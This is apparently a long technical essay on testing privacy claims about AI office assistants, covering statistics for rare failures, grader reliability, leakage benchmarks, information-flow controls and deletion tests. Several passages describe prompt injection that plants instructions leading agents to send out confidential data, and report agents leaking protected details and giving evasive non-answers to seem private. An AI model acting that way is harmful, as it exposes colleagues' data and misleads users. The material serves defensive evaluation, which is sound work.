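Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that one failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 passed prompts from a benchmark on which an unsafe system fails one prompt in a thousand and a safe system fails one in two thousand. A high success rate does not by itself make an attack a good test, because an attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of system doesn't help the tester tell them apart.

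The attack percentages are illustrative, and a tester would have to measure the real ones. One way is to switch off the access controls in a copy of the assistant and see how often the attack extracts a salary. The result would help show whether the real assistant has the same weakness, but it would not give the leakage rate in ordinary use.

### When tests are not independent

Suppose the tester writes 1,000 questions, twenty about each of 50 documents, and sees no leaks. If the questions were independent, the upper limit on the leak rate would be 0.3%. But questions about the same document probably aren't independent, since a document in a folder with the wrong permissions could leak on all twenty. In the extreme case where all questions about a document pass or fail together, the tester has in effect run 50 tests, and the upper limit is 5.8%. The actual limit is usually between these two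 figures.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Let *s* be the score on a question, *s̄* the mean score, and *n* the number of questions. The method squares the ordinary standard error, adds a term for questions that belong together, and takes the square root:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)]

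The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions *i* and *j* in the same cluster, such as two questions about the same document. If questions in a cluster tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they fail independently, the products roughly cancel out.

Accounting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analysed one model's answers, the standard error was 0.44 points if all questions were treated as independent and 1.34 if they were clustered by passage. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

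Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester may run each task several times, which raises the same problem. Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks five times each, and two of the tasks leak on all five runs. Counting ten failures in 1,000 runs gives an exact upper limit of 1.7%, while counting two failures in 200 tasks gives 3.1%. The second figure is better because only the tasks are a random sample of what staff ask. If only some runs of a task fail, a cautious tester can count the whole task as failed.

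Repeated runs are still useful. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests, and ran each prompt 20 times. A single run matched the majority result for only 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised this to 95%. The majority result is the wrong standard for leaks, though, because one disclosure matters even if the other 19 replies are safe. Repeated runs also have diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where the questions vary evenly in difficulty, running each one four times halves the variance of the overall score, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions.

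Clustered standard errors are also zero when a test finds no failures, so they don't help in that case. Bowyer and colleagues also found them unreliable when there are few clusters, and recommend Bayesian models that estimate how much clusters differ. Applying the exact method to the clusters themselves, counting each as one observation, is simpler and more cautious. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) did this when checking whether a method of evaluating AI systems raised false alarms. It found none in 54 combinations of component and operating condition, which would put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 5.4% if the combinations were independent. But they involved only 20 separate components, so the study based its verdict on those, which raised the limit to 13.9%. The evaluation method still passed, because the study had set its tolerance at 20% beforehand.

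### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A count of zero failures may mean only that the grader missed them. Two numbers describe how well a grader works. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves alone. The flagged outputs are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

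Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% grades the office assistant's citations and flags 5% of them as bad. The corrected rate of bad citations is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03/0.88, or 3.4%. In 1,000 citations, the grader flags about 31 of the 34 bad ones and about 19 good ones.

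When failures are rare, most of the grader's flags are false alarms. If only 0.1% of citations are bad, then 10,000 citations include 10 bad ones, and the same grader flags 9 of those along with about 200 good ones. It flags 2.09% of all citations, compared with 2.00% if none were bad. To tell these two cases apart, the tester would need to know the specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. If clinical summaries failed at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a test of 300,000 would include three real failures, and the same grader would produce about 6,000 false alarms.

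The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label some outputs that the model has also graded. This adds uncertainty, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes in the interval. Suppose the tester in the citation example graded 1,000 citations and estimated the grader's accuracy from 100 bad and 500 good ones. The paper's basic variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 5.5%. Nearly all of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so when failures are rare, extra labelling should go mostly to good outputs. The paper recommends labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide how to divide the labelling between good and bad outputs.

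If the grader is little better than chance, the correction's denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable and its interval very wide. The correction assumes that the grader does equally well on the labelled outputs and on the rest.

For rare failures, it is better to have people check every output the grader flags, which removes the false alarms if the people are reliable. The grader will still miss some failures, but these are easier to allow for. If it catches 90% of real failures, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 332 tests without a confirmed failure, compared with 299 if it caught them all.

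### How reliable model graders are

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The specificity is uncertain because it is based on three mistakes in 94 pairs, and the exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. The study accounted for this uncertainty by recalculating its results 10,000 times with resampled values.

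Graders in deployed products can do much worse. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, where an automated check built around a model grader was meant to catch bad conversations. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction cannot fix this result, because an observed rate of zero does not show how many failures the check missed.

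These figures understate the model's ability to notice bugs. In 220 conversations it wrote a note about a suspected bug 125 times, and most of the notes described real kinds of defect, such as mishandling the customer's confirmation of an order. But its scoring form had no category for these defects, and the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. A tester therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole grading process, including the step that turns the grader's notes into a count.

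Zhang and colleagues studied only one product, so their percentages may not carry over to others, but the pattern of misses probably will. The grader did worst on problems that nobody could see in a single reply, such as an item that appeared in the cart without the customer ordering it. A similar grader checking the office assistant might catch a salary stated outright but miss one that a colleague could work out from the difference between figures in two replies.

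Published work often gives too little information to judge the grader. Caban (2026, *Measurement Without Validity*) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters because two graders who each flag a random 5% of outputs will agree on about 90% of all outputs. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so 26 in 55 is not an estimate for the whole field.

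Caban proposes that graders reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, when their scores decide whether a system goes into use. That seems a sensible minimum. But graders who miss the same cases can agree perfectly, so the tester still needs labelled outputs to measure sensitivity.

### Fixing the rules before the test

These calculations assume that the tester chose the number of tests and the threshold without looking at the results. Suppose a supplier plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473, the number that one failure requires. Either number is right if the supplier plans for it from the start. But the extension gives an assistant whose failure rate is at the 1% threshold a second opportunity to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension raises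 it again.

Starting over is worse, because if a supplier runs fresh batches of 299 and reports only the first clean one, an assistant at the threshold has a 40% chance of passing within ten batches. A buyer who sees only the clean batch cannot detect this. Deleting failed tests has a similar effect. If Pieces had found one severe hallucination in 300,000 summaries and then reclassified it as moderate, the same data would have gone from insufficient to sufficient.

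The tester should therefore write down the failure event, threshold, number of tests, grader, stopping rule and grounds for excluding a test before starting. Kaur compares this with medicine, where drugs such as thalidomide caused harm that small trials had missed, and regulators came to require sufficiently large trials registered in advance. A plan can still allow for extensions if it sets a stricter limit at each stage to keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%. A tester who discovers a flaw halfway through can fix it, but should report the change and run the test again on new requests.

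### Releasing the individual results

Readers cannot check a result of "two failures in 1,000" from those two numbers alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each test item with the test conditions, the system's response and the score. To show this is feasible, it presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from existing benchmarks.

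With such records, a buyer could group the office assistant's failures by document and recalculate the interval. The buyer could also regrade a sample of the replies, look for near-duplicate questions, or reweight the results to match what its own staff ask. By comparing the records with the plan, the buyer could see whether the supplier had dropped any tests.

Publishing test items also lets developers train on them, which would make later scores misleading. In the salary test, the records might contain salaries. The supplier could use invented employees, or show the full records only to an auditor and publish each score with its document number. Readers could use the scores and document numbers to recalculate the interval, but not to check the grader.

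## Claims about what the system discloses while it works

The salary claim in the template covers what the office assistant tells the person who asks. But the assistant also sends email, and people who are allowed to read a file are not always allowed to share its contents. Suppose the head of finance asks the assistant to send a customer a breakdown of project costs. She can open every salary record, so the assistant would pass a check on her access rights even if it attached the whole team's salaries to the email.

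### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, proposed in 2004, suits such cases. It defines privacy as information flowing in line with the norms of the setting it came from. For example, nobody minds that the payroll department knows an employee's salary. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow by five parameters. The table uses them to describe one flow that the organisation permits and one that it forbids.

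| Parameter | Permitted flow | Forbidden flow |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Priya, an engineer | Priya, an engineer |
| Sender | The assistant, acting for the head of finance | The assistant, acting for the head of finance |
| Recipient | The firm that runs the payroll | A customer |
| Information type | Monthly salary | Monthly salary |
| Condition of transfer | The firm uses the figure only to pay her | The customer wants to see what the project costs |

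A rule that simply marked salaries as secret would not distinguish between these flows, so it would either block the payroll or need exceptions for it. The condition matters as well as the recipient. The organisation would presumably also forbid sending Priya's salary to the payroll firm for a pay survey that the firm planned to publish.

Contextual integrity also protects the colleague whose salary sat in an open spreadsheet. A mistake in a folder's permissions does not change how staff expect information about their pay to be shared, so a buyer can define a failure as a disclosure that breaks the norm, whether or not the system had permission to read the file. However, somebody has to write the norms down, and people disagree about them. For AgentCIScope, a benchmark of office tasks, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each item in three roles: a person who distrusts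 organisations with their data, one who weighs costs against benefits, and one who rarely worries. They kept an item as protected only if all three roles agreed. A human reviewer checked 157 of these items and disagreed with about 6% of them. For example, the reviewer thought that hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences to give better service.

### Running a leakage test

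In one AgentCIScope task, a recruiting coordinator asks an AI agent to email an engineering manager about where each job candidate stands. The files contain the interview stages the manager needs, along with a note that one candidate disclosed a criminal record from 2017, which the manager should not receive. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra copied the note into the email.

A tester could build a similar test for the office assistant in five steps:

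1. Write down the flows. List the recipient, the items that the task needs and the items that the recipient should not get. Check that somebody could complete the task with the needed items alone, since otherwise every success would count as a leak.
2. Plant both sets of items in files that the assistant has to open. Guo and colleagues run a script to confirm that every protected value is really there, which rules out the mistake of testing for salaries in a folder of product manuals. Made-up values that appear nowhere else, known as canaries, make a copied item easy to find.
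3. Give the assistant an ordinary request that calls only for the needed items. The request should not ask for the protected ones or hint that the recipient may have them.
4. Record every outgoing channel, including emails, chat messages, calendar entries, shared documents and web requests. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, examine every action that changes something or communicates with somebody.
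5. Score each run for two things: whether the assistant completed the task, and whether any protected item reached someone who should not have it.

Small choices in these steps affect the result. Staab and colleagues leave words such as "confidential" out of their planted files, so the agent has to infer from context what is sensitive. A tester whose real files carry such marks should probably keep them. In the hiring task, Guo and colleagues asked for a complete and precise email that used the source's own wording, which gives an agent a reason to copy more than it should. A test made up entirely of such requests would overstate the leakage rate, although people do write them.

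Grading is harder than searching for the planted text. Goel and Gurevych (2026) combined a text search with a model grader in *Capable but Careless*, a study of agents that operate a user's apps. Their scoring counted a leak only if the output closely matched the protected item, so it missed an agent that wrote "PIP" for "Performance Improvement Plan". On 50 runs that people also graded, chance-corrected agreement with the scoring was high (0.89), so such misses were probably uncommon. Leaks by inference are a bigger problem. Staab and colleagues point out that a message can omit a protected fact but give the recipient enough context to deduce it. To catch that, a grader needs to know what the recipient already knows.

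### Leakage per task and per item

Most test tasks contain several protected items, so a tester can calculate two leakage rates. Leakage per task, the rate used in the claim template, is the share of tasks in which at least one protected item leaks. Leakage per item is the share of all protected items that reach the wrong person.

Fu and colleagues report both for CI-Work, a benchmark of 125 office scenarios in which an agent writes to a superior, a subordinate, a colleague or someone outside the company. Each scenario normally contains four items that the task needs and four that the recipient should not get. A language model simulates the email, chat and calendar tools, and a model grader decides which items the agent's final message disclosed. Across nine models, leakage per task ran from 15.8% to 50.9%. Three of them show how the measures relate:

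| Model | Leakage per task | Leakage per item | Needed items delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

Newer models have replaced all three, but the gap between the two leakage columns does not depend on the models being current. If GPT-5 had leaked each item independently with a probability of 11.2%, it would have leaked at least one item in 1 − 0.888⁴, or about 38%, of tasks. It did so in 28%, so an agent that disclosed one protected item was more likely to disclose another in the same task.

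The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of protected items per task from one to twelve and kept the number of needed items the same, GPT-5 leaked at least one protected item in a larger share of tasks but leaked a smaller share of the protected items overall. A supplier that reports leakage per item can therefore lower its reported rate by adding more protected items to each task.

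Someone who uses an assistant all week may care whether it leaks anything across many tasks, not just in one. Staab and colleagues tested agents on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. Depending on the model, the agents avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. The sequence rates are close to what we would expect if leaks were independent across tasks. For example, 0.895⁶ is about 51%.

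AgentCIScope, published by Guo and colleagues in October 2026, covers more recent systems. It tested 12 agents that combined eight models with four agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The 936 tasks involved 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, but the share of tasks in which an agent leaked information ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in one framework and 43.6% in another, which is a good reason to test the whole system, not only the model. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run.

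The amount the agents leaked varied greatly with the type of information. On average they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card items and 29.4% of the US social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. Agents seem to be more careful with information that looks sensitive by itself. A salary looks sensitive, so a good result on salaries may be weak evidence about whether the office assistant would tell a customer why Priya is away this week.

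### Systems that refuse

An assistant that sends nothing can't disclose anything, which can distort a comparison of how much different assistants disclose. Goel and Gurevych found how large this distortion can be when they tested fifteen agents in May 2026, using 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and three other apps. Twelve of the agents leaked information in more than half of the scenarios.

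Two of the others seemed about equally private. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 18.8%. But GPT-5.4 gave an empty or evasive response in 41.9% of scenarios, and Opus 4.7 did so in only 1.7%. Goel and Gurevych correct for this by dividing the leakage rate *L* by the share of tasks that the agent attempted, where *R* is the refusal rate:

leakage among attempted tasks = *L* / (1 − *R*)

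For GPT-5.4 this gives 0.188 / (1 − 0.419), or 32.4%. The figure for Opus 4.7 hardly changes, at 14.0%. So Opus 4.7's low rate came mostly from what it included in its answers, while much of GPT-5.4's came from not answering.

If an agent refuses mainly the risky tasks, its corrected rate looks better than it would on the full set, because the tasks it attempts are easier than average. It is safer to also report the share of all tasks that the agent completed without a leak, since refusing and leaking both lower it. From Goel and Gurevych's figures, this share is about 31% for GPT-5.4 and at least 67% for Opus 4.7. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leakage of the nine models in CI-Work, but that result is less impressive because it delivered only about half of what the recipients needed.

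None of these rates predicts how often an assistant would leak in an ordinary office. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other agents had completed the task and leaked, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. Selecting tasks this way makes it easier to find weaknesses and compare agents, but it inflates the rates. A buyer who wants an estimate for the office assistant has to sample from the tasks it would give the assistant.

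The evidence on whether instructions help is mixed. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to name the recipient, and what that recipient may properly know, before writing anything. Leakage among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents completed more tasks. A similar instruction helped much less when Fu and colleagues gave it to GPT-5. Leakage per task fell from 27.8% to 22.1%, and the share of needed items delivered fell from 93% to 85%. In Staab and colleagues' tests, a basic privacy instruction changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points. The setting may explain some of the difference, because Goel and Gurevych's agents received the whole workspace as text and wrote a single output, while the other agents had to search for information with tools. An instruction takes little effort to try, but a supplier that relies on one should test it on the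 system it sells.

### Information-flow control

Sampling cannot show that the assistant never sends payroll data to a customer. To guarantee that, the supplier needs a control between the model and the outside world that blocks the transfer whatever the model produces. Information-flow control does this by labelling data and checking the labels before anything leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for AI agents called FIDES.

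Suppose the label on a salary file lists two permitted readers, Ana and Ben, and the label on a project plan lists Ana, Ben and Carla. The assistant reads both files and drafts a summary. The label on the summary lists only the people who appear on both lists:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Carla} = {Ana, Ben}

This happens even if the summary contains no salaries, because it is hard to tell which inputs influenced a model's output. When the model tries to email the summary to Carla, a separate program compares the recipient with the label and blocks the email. That program is ordinary code, so no wording in a document can change its decision.

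Another label records whether data come from a trusted source. It protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. Anything the model produces after reading untrusted text is also labelled untrusted, and the checking program can refuse to make a payment or send a message because of that label.

Labels spread quickly under these rules, so FIDES keeps some text away from the main model. It stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then issue a request to send "document 3" to Ana without receiving the document's contents. If the plan depends on those contents, a separate model with no access to tools can read the document and return an answer as short as yes or no.

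Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can prevent direct flows of protected data to places that the labels forbid. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choices or timing. A colleague who can see that the assistant opened the redundancy policy straight after Priya's file might guess why. The proof also takes several things on trust:

- The labels have to be right. If the supplier copies them from folder permissions, the label on the misplaced salary spreadsheet will list every employee as a reader, and the check will let the salaries through.
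- Every tool that can send data out has to go through the check and describe its recipients correctly.
- The attacker can plant text in the data that the agent reads, but cannot change the user's requests, the model or the system's own instructions.

Even correct labels capture only part of contextual integrity. A list of readers specifies the recipient well, but it doesn't specify the condition of transfer. For example, the payroll firm would still be on the list if it wanted salaries for its survey.

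The buyer also needs to know which rule the program applies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that allows an agent to send data if every recipient is a permitted reader, or if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to send. This stops an attacker from extracting data by prompt injection, but it does not stop mistakes. If the assistant reads only trusted files and then puts salaries in the customer's cost breakdown, the program still allows the email. The leakage tests described above involve no attacker, so this rule might have prevented few of the leaks they found. A supplier that wants to claim "never" for payroll data has to enforce the list of permitted readers every time data is sent.

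Enforcement makes an agent less useful. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with prompt injections. A basic agent without checks carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, excluding a few cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had misjudged. But the checks cut the basic agent's completion of ordinary tasks in the Slack messaging app from 93% to 20%. FIDES, which can hide text in variables, completed 48% of them with the same checks. These figures are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and FIDES completed more tasks with a stronger model.

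### Checking commands as they run

An email is fairly easy to check because the program has the recipients and the text before it is sent. Many agents can also run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start any program on a computer. Nobody can reliably tell from the text of a command which files it will read or where it will send them. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by monitoring what each command does.

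Flowsh runs the command in a closed environment and notes every file the command opens. It adds each file's label to a running label for the command. Before a network request leaves, Flowsh compares this label with the destination and holds the request back if the rule forbids it, because nobody can recall data once a server has it. Flowsh keeps changes to files in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the rule allows and otherwise asks the user. The labels stay attached to the files, so a restriction still holds when the assistant opens the file in a new conversation a week later.

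In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to compare a confidential design with published work. One paper the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a program that would send the design to an attacker. Flowsh then asks the user for approval and warns that confidential data might be sent out. If the agent had asked for approval of every command, the user would probably have been approving them routinely by then.

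Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive closed environment that asks for approval whenever it cannot guarantee that an action is safe. On office-type tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task but completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On a benchmark of technical tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and completed 9.7 points fewer. None of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker had full control of the model's output after the injection. Treated as a sample, 19 cases with no successful attacks would rule out only success rates above about 15%. The case for Flowsh therefore rests on its design, which the attacks tested for flaws.

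Flowsh is designed to be cautious. It counts a file as read if a command merely opens it, and it gives everything the command writes the combined label of everything the command read. If Flowsh loses track of which files a command opened, it assumes the command may have read any of them. These choices protect the guarantee but also put restrictive labels on data that do not need them.

### Label creep

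Suppose the head of finance asks the assistant about one salary in the morning and continues the same conversation all day. Everything the assistant writes for her afterwards may carry the salary's label, including an email to the whole office about lunch. The check would then block the email, although it contains nothing about pay. This steady spread of restrictive labels is called label creep.

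Gregory, Domico and colleagues studied how far the layout of a system can reduce label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (November 2026). They used a simulation with no language model. Each simulated task consists of up to 20 tool calls, some of which depend on the results of others, and the calls are divided among several agents. Some calls introduce sensitive data. An agent that receives such data keeps the sensitive label from then on, and so does any agent it passes the data to. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

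Labels spread least when agents could communicate directly. When data had to travel through other agents, those agents picked up the label too, although they had no use for the data. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a task of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of sensitive calls by about five percentage points, compared with a layout that had exactly the connections the task needed. Across nine layouts, the loss tended to be smaller when more of the possible connections existed, with a rank correlation of up to −0.96. Nine layouts is a small sample, but the direction of the result is unsurprising given the mechanism.

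Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread, but it created more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped as well. Even the best layout could not prevent the spread entirely, because some tasks have to use sensitive data early and do other work afterwards.

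The measure probably overstates the practical loss, since a call that runs under a sensitive label may still be allowed, such as an email about salaries to the payroll firm. How much work an office would lose depends on how often its staff mix sensitive and ordinary business in one conversation, which a simulation of random tasks cannot measure. The buyer of the office assistant could keep payroll questions in separate conversations or give them to a separate assistant.

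The other remedy is declassification, which means lowering a label on purpose. Kolluri and colleagues do not let their agent ask for a general lowering of the label on private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Instead, they have a person approve the specific transfer. A supplier that allows such releases can claim only that payroll data never reach anyone outside the list of readers without approval.

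### Two claims for the office assistant

The supplier can now replace part of "it keeps your data private" with two claims that need different evidence. The thresholds are examples.

| Field | Claim tested by sampling | Claim tested by examining the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Release 4.2 | Release 4.2, enforcing the list of readers on every transfer |
| Population of use | Requests in an ordinary month that involve writing to somebody | Every transfer by email, calendar, shared document or web request |
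| Assumed attacker | None | Someone who can plant text in what the assistant reads |
| Failure event | A recipient gets salary, health or disciplinary information about a colleague, against the written norms | Content from a payroll file reaches someone who is not on the file's list of readers |
| Measure | Leakage per task, among attempted tasks | Any occurrence |
| Threshold | At most 1%, with at least 90% of all tasks completed without a leak | Zero |
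| Confidence level | 95% | No percentage, since the evidence is not a sample |
| Exclusions | Contractors' accounts | Wrongly labelled files, inference from the assistant's choices or timing, and releases that a named person approved |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or any change to the model, tools or permissions | Any change to the tools, labels or checking program |

For the sampled claim, 299 attempted tasks without a leak would be enough to rule out a leakage rate of 1%. The tester may have to set more tasks than that, because the assistant may refuse some. If it refused as often as GPT-5.4 did in Goel and Gurevych's study, the tester would have to set about 515 tasks, and the assistant would fail the requirement to complete 90% of them.

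For the other claim, an inspector would list every route by which data can leave the system and confirm that each one passes through the check. A single route that bypasses the check, such as the description field of a calendar invitation, refutes the claim. The inspector would also compare the labels on the payroll files with the organisation's list of who may read them, and see whether the labels stay attached when somebody copies a file or the assistant quotes from it. A good way to try to refute the claim is to replace the model with a script that tries to send payroll content through every tool, since a working check would block every attempt.

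If the check holds whatever the model produces, the supplier can change the model without inspecting the mechanism again. The sampled claim applies only to the old model, but the buyer still needs such a claim for the new one, because the mechanism would not stop the assistant from sending out a salary from the misplaced spreadsheet.

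## Claims about storage, deletion and use for training

The checks on the office assistant's outgoing messages do not cover the supplier, which receives every request and may keep a copy. Suppliers often address this in one sentence, "we do not keep or train on your data". That sentence contains at least five claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The 30 days and the two support engineers in this table are examples.

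| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier stores conversations and uploaded files, and nothing derived from them | A stored profile of an employee | An inspector, sometimes a customer |
| It stores no conversation for longer than 30 days | A copy that is 31 days old | An inspector |
| Only two named support engineers can read conversations | Anyone else opening one | An inspector |
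| When a user deletes a conversation, nothing from it remains after 30 days | The assistant recalls a fact from it on day 31 | A customer or an inspector |
| No conversation enters the training of any model | A model that has plainly learned text planted in a conversation | An inspector, sometimes a customer |

The retention and training claims interact. If the supplier trains a model on a conversation on day 10 and deletes the conversation on day 30, it has kept its promise about storage, but the model may still carry traces of the text.

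### What developers promise

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the consumer chatbot terms of six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It examined 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside the chatbot. Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but announced in August 2025 that it would start training on users' chats unless they opted out.

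The retention periods varied a great deal:

- Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose 3 or 36. It kept chats that human reviewers had seen for three years, detached from the user's account.
- Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training, and for five years otherwise.
- Meta promised to keep information for as long as it needed it, a promise that almost no observation could refute.

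Google and OpenAI disclosed that people might review chats, and Google asked users not to enter anything confidential. Removing the account name does not always hide who wrote a chat. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one person from chats that contractors had reviewed for Meta.

Business customers usually had better terms, and developers typically did not train on their data unless they opted in. The buyer of the office assistant therefore learns little from the consumer policy. But the developer probably treats an employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account as a consumer.

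The documents that set out these terms have since changed, and the terms may have changed too. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025, later revised) cites versions of the Anthropic, Gemini and OpenAI policies from January and February 2026. A claim about retention should therefore name the version of the policy as well as the version of the software. It should also name every document that applies, since King and colleagues had to read six for OpenAI alone.

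### Testing deletion from outside

An employee can test a deletion claim by telling the office assistant an invented fact, deleting the conversation, and asking about the fact after the supplier's deadline has passed. If the assistant still states the fact, the claim is false. If it does not, the supplier may have deleted the fact, but it is also possible that the assistant declined to answer, that its search missed the record, or that the supplier cut the link to the user's account and left the data on a disk.

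Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, ran tests of this kind in June and July 2026 on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people with unusual personal details, covering 83 attributes such as health, income and family. In some conversations the details came up in passing, and in others the user pasted in text that contained requests to remember them. They then questioned the agents directly and indirectly under three settings: with all memory on, with the chat history deleted but the agent's separate long-term memory kept, and with both deleted.

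Forty-eight hours after both were deleted, the agents still revealed the requested detail in 2.1% of answers for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini, 10.4% for Copilot, 15.4% for Replika and 17.8% for ChatGPT. The details ChatGPT revealed included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa.

An agent is unlikely to guess a diagnosis like that, so the result for ChatGPT is convincing. The lowest rates are less convincing. Jarin and colleagues report no control accounts that had never received the details, and an agent could guess some attributes, such as a person's country. Their model grader agreed with human labels 99% of the time, but a 1% error rate matters when the measured rate is 2%. The option to delete all memories was unavailable for Gemini, so that test covers only the deletion that the product allowed.

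Jarin and colleagues chose a 48-hour delay because providers warn that deletion takes time to spread through their systems. Recall after two days refutes a promise of immediate deletion, but is consistent with a promise to delete within 30 days.

Deleting Copilot's long-term memory seems to have had almost no effect on details that had come up in passing. Direct questions recovered them in 24.8% of answers before the deletion and 23.8% afterwards. For details that had come from pasted text, the rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The test used only two invented people, so it is hard to know whether this difference reflects how Copilot stores information or something peculiar to the accounts.

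The study also shows that the page where an agent lists its memories can be incomplete, so a customer should not rely on it. With the chat history deleted, Gemini and Copilot listed none of the details that had come up in passing, but direct questions recovered about 30% of the attributes from Gemini and 35% from Copilot. Those details may have come from a hidden memory or from chats that the provider had not finished deleting.

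An assistant's failure to reveal a detail after deletion is weak evidence that the detail was deleted. Before the researchers deleted Claude's long-term memory, direct questions recovered details mentioned in passing in only 10.1% of answers. So even if deletion did nothing, Claude would fail to reveal a given detail about 90% of the time. On the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, one such failure scores (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.05 out of a possible 1. A tester can get much stronger evidence by using only facts that the assistant recalled reliably just before the deletion, and by putting the same questions to an account that was never given those facts. But even a perfect score is evidence only about what the assistant can retrieve, because the supplier's backups could still hold everything.

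### Planting text to detect training

Testing whether a supplier trains on conversations is harder, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it. The usual method is to plant canaries, which are made-up pieces of data also used in leakage tests. The tester writes 100 similar passages, puts a randomly chosen one in a conversation and keeps the other 99 private as controls. When the supplier releases a new model, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each passage.

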